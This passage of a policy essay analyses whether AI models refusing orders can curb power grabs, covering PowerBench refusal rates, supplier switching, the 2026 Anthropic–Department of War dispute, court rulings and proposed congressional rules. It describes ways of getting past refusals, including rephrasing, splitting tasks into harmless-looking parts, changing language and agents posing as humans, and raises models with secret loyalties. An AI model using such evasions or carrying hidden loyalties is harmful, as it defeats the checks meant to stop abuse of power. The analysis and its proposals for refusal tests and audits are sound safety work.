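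None of these figures measures how often a model would refuse to help with a coup. Many of the requests express ordinary ambition, such as wanting a promotion, so helping is often reasonable. A model might refuse an openly illegal order much more often. But each test was a single message, and a determined user would argue, rephrase or split the task into harmless-looking parts. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary test on eight models, switching it on reduced refusals on average.

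### Choosing the least reluctant model

The models' average refusal rates across all four kinds of request ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 per cent. Without the control requests, the range was 1.0 to 35.1 per cent.

A user who can choose between models faces the lowest refusal rate among those good enough for the job, rather than the average rate they would face if they had to take one at random. Suppose five capable models refuse a certain kind of request 35, 30, 20, 10 and 1 per cent of the time. The average is about 19 per cent, but a user who picks the most compliant model faces 1 per cent. If the refusal rates of the four stricter models all doubled, the average would rise to about 38 per cent, but this user would still face 1 per cent.

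However, switching to a more compliant model helps the user only if that model is capable enough for the task. If the most compliant of the five models were too weak to plan a military operation, the user would have to move to the next one and face a refusal rate of 10 per cent. A developer with a large technical lead can therefore prevent more by refusing than a developer with several equals, but its refusal loses much of its effect when a competitor catches up.

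Users can also change how they ask. PowerBench includes the same requests in eight languages, and models often refused more in some languages than in others, although which languages varied by model. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shifted power. An executive whose AI agents identified themselves honestly would therefore get more refusals, but Martorell and colleagues point out that this gives agents a reason to pose as humans. Nationality had a smaller effect. Models were slightly more willing to help people from other countries take power from Americans than the reverse.

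Having many suppliers makes a compliant one easier to find. Suppose each supplier independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order. The chance that they all refuse is 59 per cent with five suppliers and 8 per cent with 24.

This conflicts with the advice to buy military AI from several developers to protect against secret loyalties, unless every company's systems must approve each order. If a government buys from five companies, refusal protects least when it can use any one of them and most when all five must agree, though needing all five would also slow its army down.

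### What Anthropic refused in 2026

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) shows what can happen when one supplier refuses. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses".

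Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Department of War to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

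Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account in the record of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

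The restrictions in this dispute were terms of a contract, and Claude itself did not refuse anything. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the terms. It couldn't see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model the department was already running. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else. The episode is therefore evidence about what happens when a company refuses, and only indirectly about what would happen if its AI did.

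### The department's response and OpenAI's terms

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of War allowed itself up to six months to replace Claude.

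OpenAI agreed that same day to supply the department with AI for classified work. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI published some of the terms on 28 February and announced additional wording on surveillance on 2 March.

| Issue | Anthropic's existing terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most national security work | "All lawful purposes", with stated limits |
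| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, company-run safety filters and cleared staff |

The department got the wording it had demanded, but it is not clear that its new supplier has fewer scruples. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against automating high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. It also says its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI can run its own filters and check how the department uses the models. OpenAI argues that the models can't power fully autonomous weapons because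 they don't run on equipment in the field.

The contract's limit on weapons is still weaker, as written, than a plain ban, because it applies only where some rule already requires human control, and the department writes some of those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to current laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen the limit. The text OpenAI published gives a date for the department's directive on testing autonomous weapons, but gives no date in the sentence on human control. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms, but the department could then look for another supplier, as it did in February.

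OpenAI was willing to replace Anthropic, but it also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and asked for the same terms to be offered to every AI company.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two different laws against it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on 26 March. In her full judgment on 27 August, she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused the law on supply chain risks. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

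Lin's ruling protects a supplier from some kinds of punishment, but it doesn't require the department to keep a supplier whose restrictions it doesn't accept. She wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Even if Anthropic won completely, officials could still change supplier whenever one refused.

In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined in April to suspend the department's second designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the unresolved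 contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion at length, reports that the majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant. It was enough that the company shaped Claude's behaviour through training and could do so again in each new version. Every developer shapes its models this way, so a model trained to refuse certain orders might give the department grounds to exclude its maker, however good the reasons for the refusals.

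A model that refused only illegal orders would be easier to defend, because the department asked only for lawful uses. Such law-following AI would in principle satisfy the clause that Anthropic rejected, and the argument would then be about who decides what is lawful. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the case against Anthropic, objected that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and the department might raise the same objection to a model that checked each order against the law.

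The litigation also shows how difficult such checks could be. A law-following AI working in the department's procurement office in March 2026 would have had to decide whether to process the designations. Months later, after lengthy argument, a judge found one of them unlawful, and three other judges disagreed about the other.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the decision, arguing that it puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Both designations could still reach the Supreme Court.

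### Whether the department's switch was redirection

After one supplier refused a term, the department got another to accept a version of it within about a day, as the argument about redirection predicts. Hegseth had told Anthropic in advance that he had alternatives. This supports the working assumption that nearly every determined government would change suppliers if one refused, although it is a single case.

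But the case doesn't show that someone trying to seize power got around a safeguard. Nobody has established that the department wanted Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for a power grab. It said it wanted to stop a private company from having a veto over military operations, and OpenAI says officials told the company that they considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. If OpenAI's filters work as described, the department may now have a supplier that is better able to enforce the same limits.

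Switching suppliers was also difficult for the department, which needed months to remove Claude. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials evidently still wanted the company's best technology, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power but also gave the government a reason to threaten compulsion rather than simply change supplier.

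The delay would have done little to stop a coup. Claude stayed available to the military during the phase-out, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier. A president who needed obedient AI for a few weeks could have used Claude while negotiating with the new supplier.

Punishing one company may also make the next one less likely to refuse. According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If four suppliers would each refuse a dangerous term, but two changed their minds after seeing the first one punished, the first company's refusal would have made a compliant supplier easier to find.

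A refusal may also attract support and public scrutiny. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic's case in their personal capacities, as did groups of retired senior military officers and 149 former judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Forethought says the conflict drew Congress's attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the department from buying AI for all lawful purposes, but it made a private negotiation public, so legislators could respond to it.

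### Rules for one supplier and rules for all

A rule that binds every supplier raises the lowest refusal rate, which is the one that matters to a user who can choose between them. Suppose a president has a 40 per cent chance of seizing power with obedient AI and a 10 per cent chance without it, and five companies could supply it. If four refuse, the president signs with the fifth and the chance stays at 40 per cent. If a law makes all five sell only models that refuse to help with a coup, and nobody can get round it, the chance falls to 10 per cent. If the president has a one in three chance of getting round the law, the overall chance of seizing power is 20 per cent.

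Getting around such a law would take more effort than changing suppliers. The president could ask the legislature to repeal it, order an agency to ignore it, or have government engineers retrain a model that anyone can download. A repeal would be public, and the other two options would need people who might refuse or talk. The law also would not bind foreign suppliers, although an American president would find it hard to justify running the army on Chinese AI.

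The effect of a common rule depends on who writes it. Hegseth's January memorandum applied to every supplier and removed limits. An existing executive order requires all AI in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Both show that the government can set terms for the whole market. But a president can withdraw an executive order, so a rule meant to restrain presidents has to come from Congress.

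Congress had made some progress by the autumn of 2026. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that included rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The rules would bind the defence department, so they would apply whichever company supplied the technology. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to allow human supervision and intervention, keep records of how they select targets, and comply with the law of armed conflict. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

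These rules address accidents better than they address coups. Their central principle is that commanders should exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and the weapons would need a manual override. That is a sensible precaution against a malfunction, but a weapon that its commander can always override offers no protection if the commander is staging the coup. The records of target selection might help a court afterwards, if the courts were still functioning.

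The Arms Control Association notes that the draft's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in rival proposals from Democratic senators. The draft would give important testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, so more systems could need testing while the number of testers falls.

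Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. The two chambers still had to agree on a text. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would have the defence department create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Congress could learn more from the reporting about how the military uses AI, but a supplier could ignore the voluntary guidance.

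A law on what the department may do applies to every supplier and to models the government builds itself, but it relies on officials to obey it, and anyone attempting a coup has already decided to break the law. A law on what the department's AI must refuse could still work against such officials, but only if the refusal survived retraining and nobody could override it.

Congress could combine them by allowing the department to buy only models that pass a test of whether they refuse illegal orders. The department already evaluates each new Claude model before approving it for operations, so the test would not add a stage to procurement. The test could include an order to surround the legislature, and the same order split into harmless-looking pieces. An office that reports to Congress would have to set the test and see the results, since the department could otherwise pass whichever model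 it preferred. Auditors would also need to check the models for secret loyalties, because a model could refuse illegal orders from everyone except one person.

Voluntary action could cover some of the time before a law exists. Forethought proposes that AI researchers form a coalition and individually pledge not to work on certain uses, which would avoid the competition-law problems companies might face if they agreed on a boycott. Its model is the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by Manhattan Project veterans, which supported civilian control of atomic energy. Such a pledge could affect several suppliers at once, because the same small group of specialists could work for any of them. But its influence depends on whether companies still need those specialists, and AI is doing a growing share of their work.
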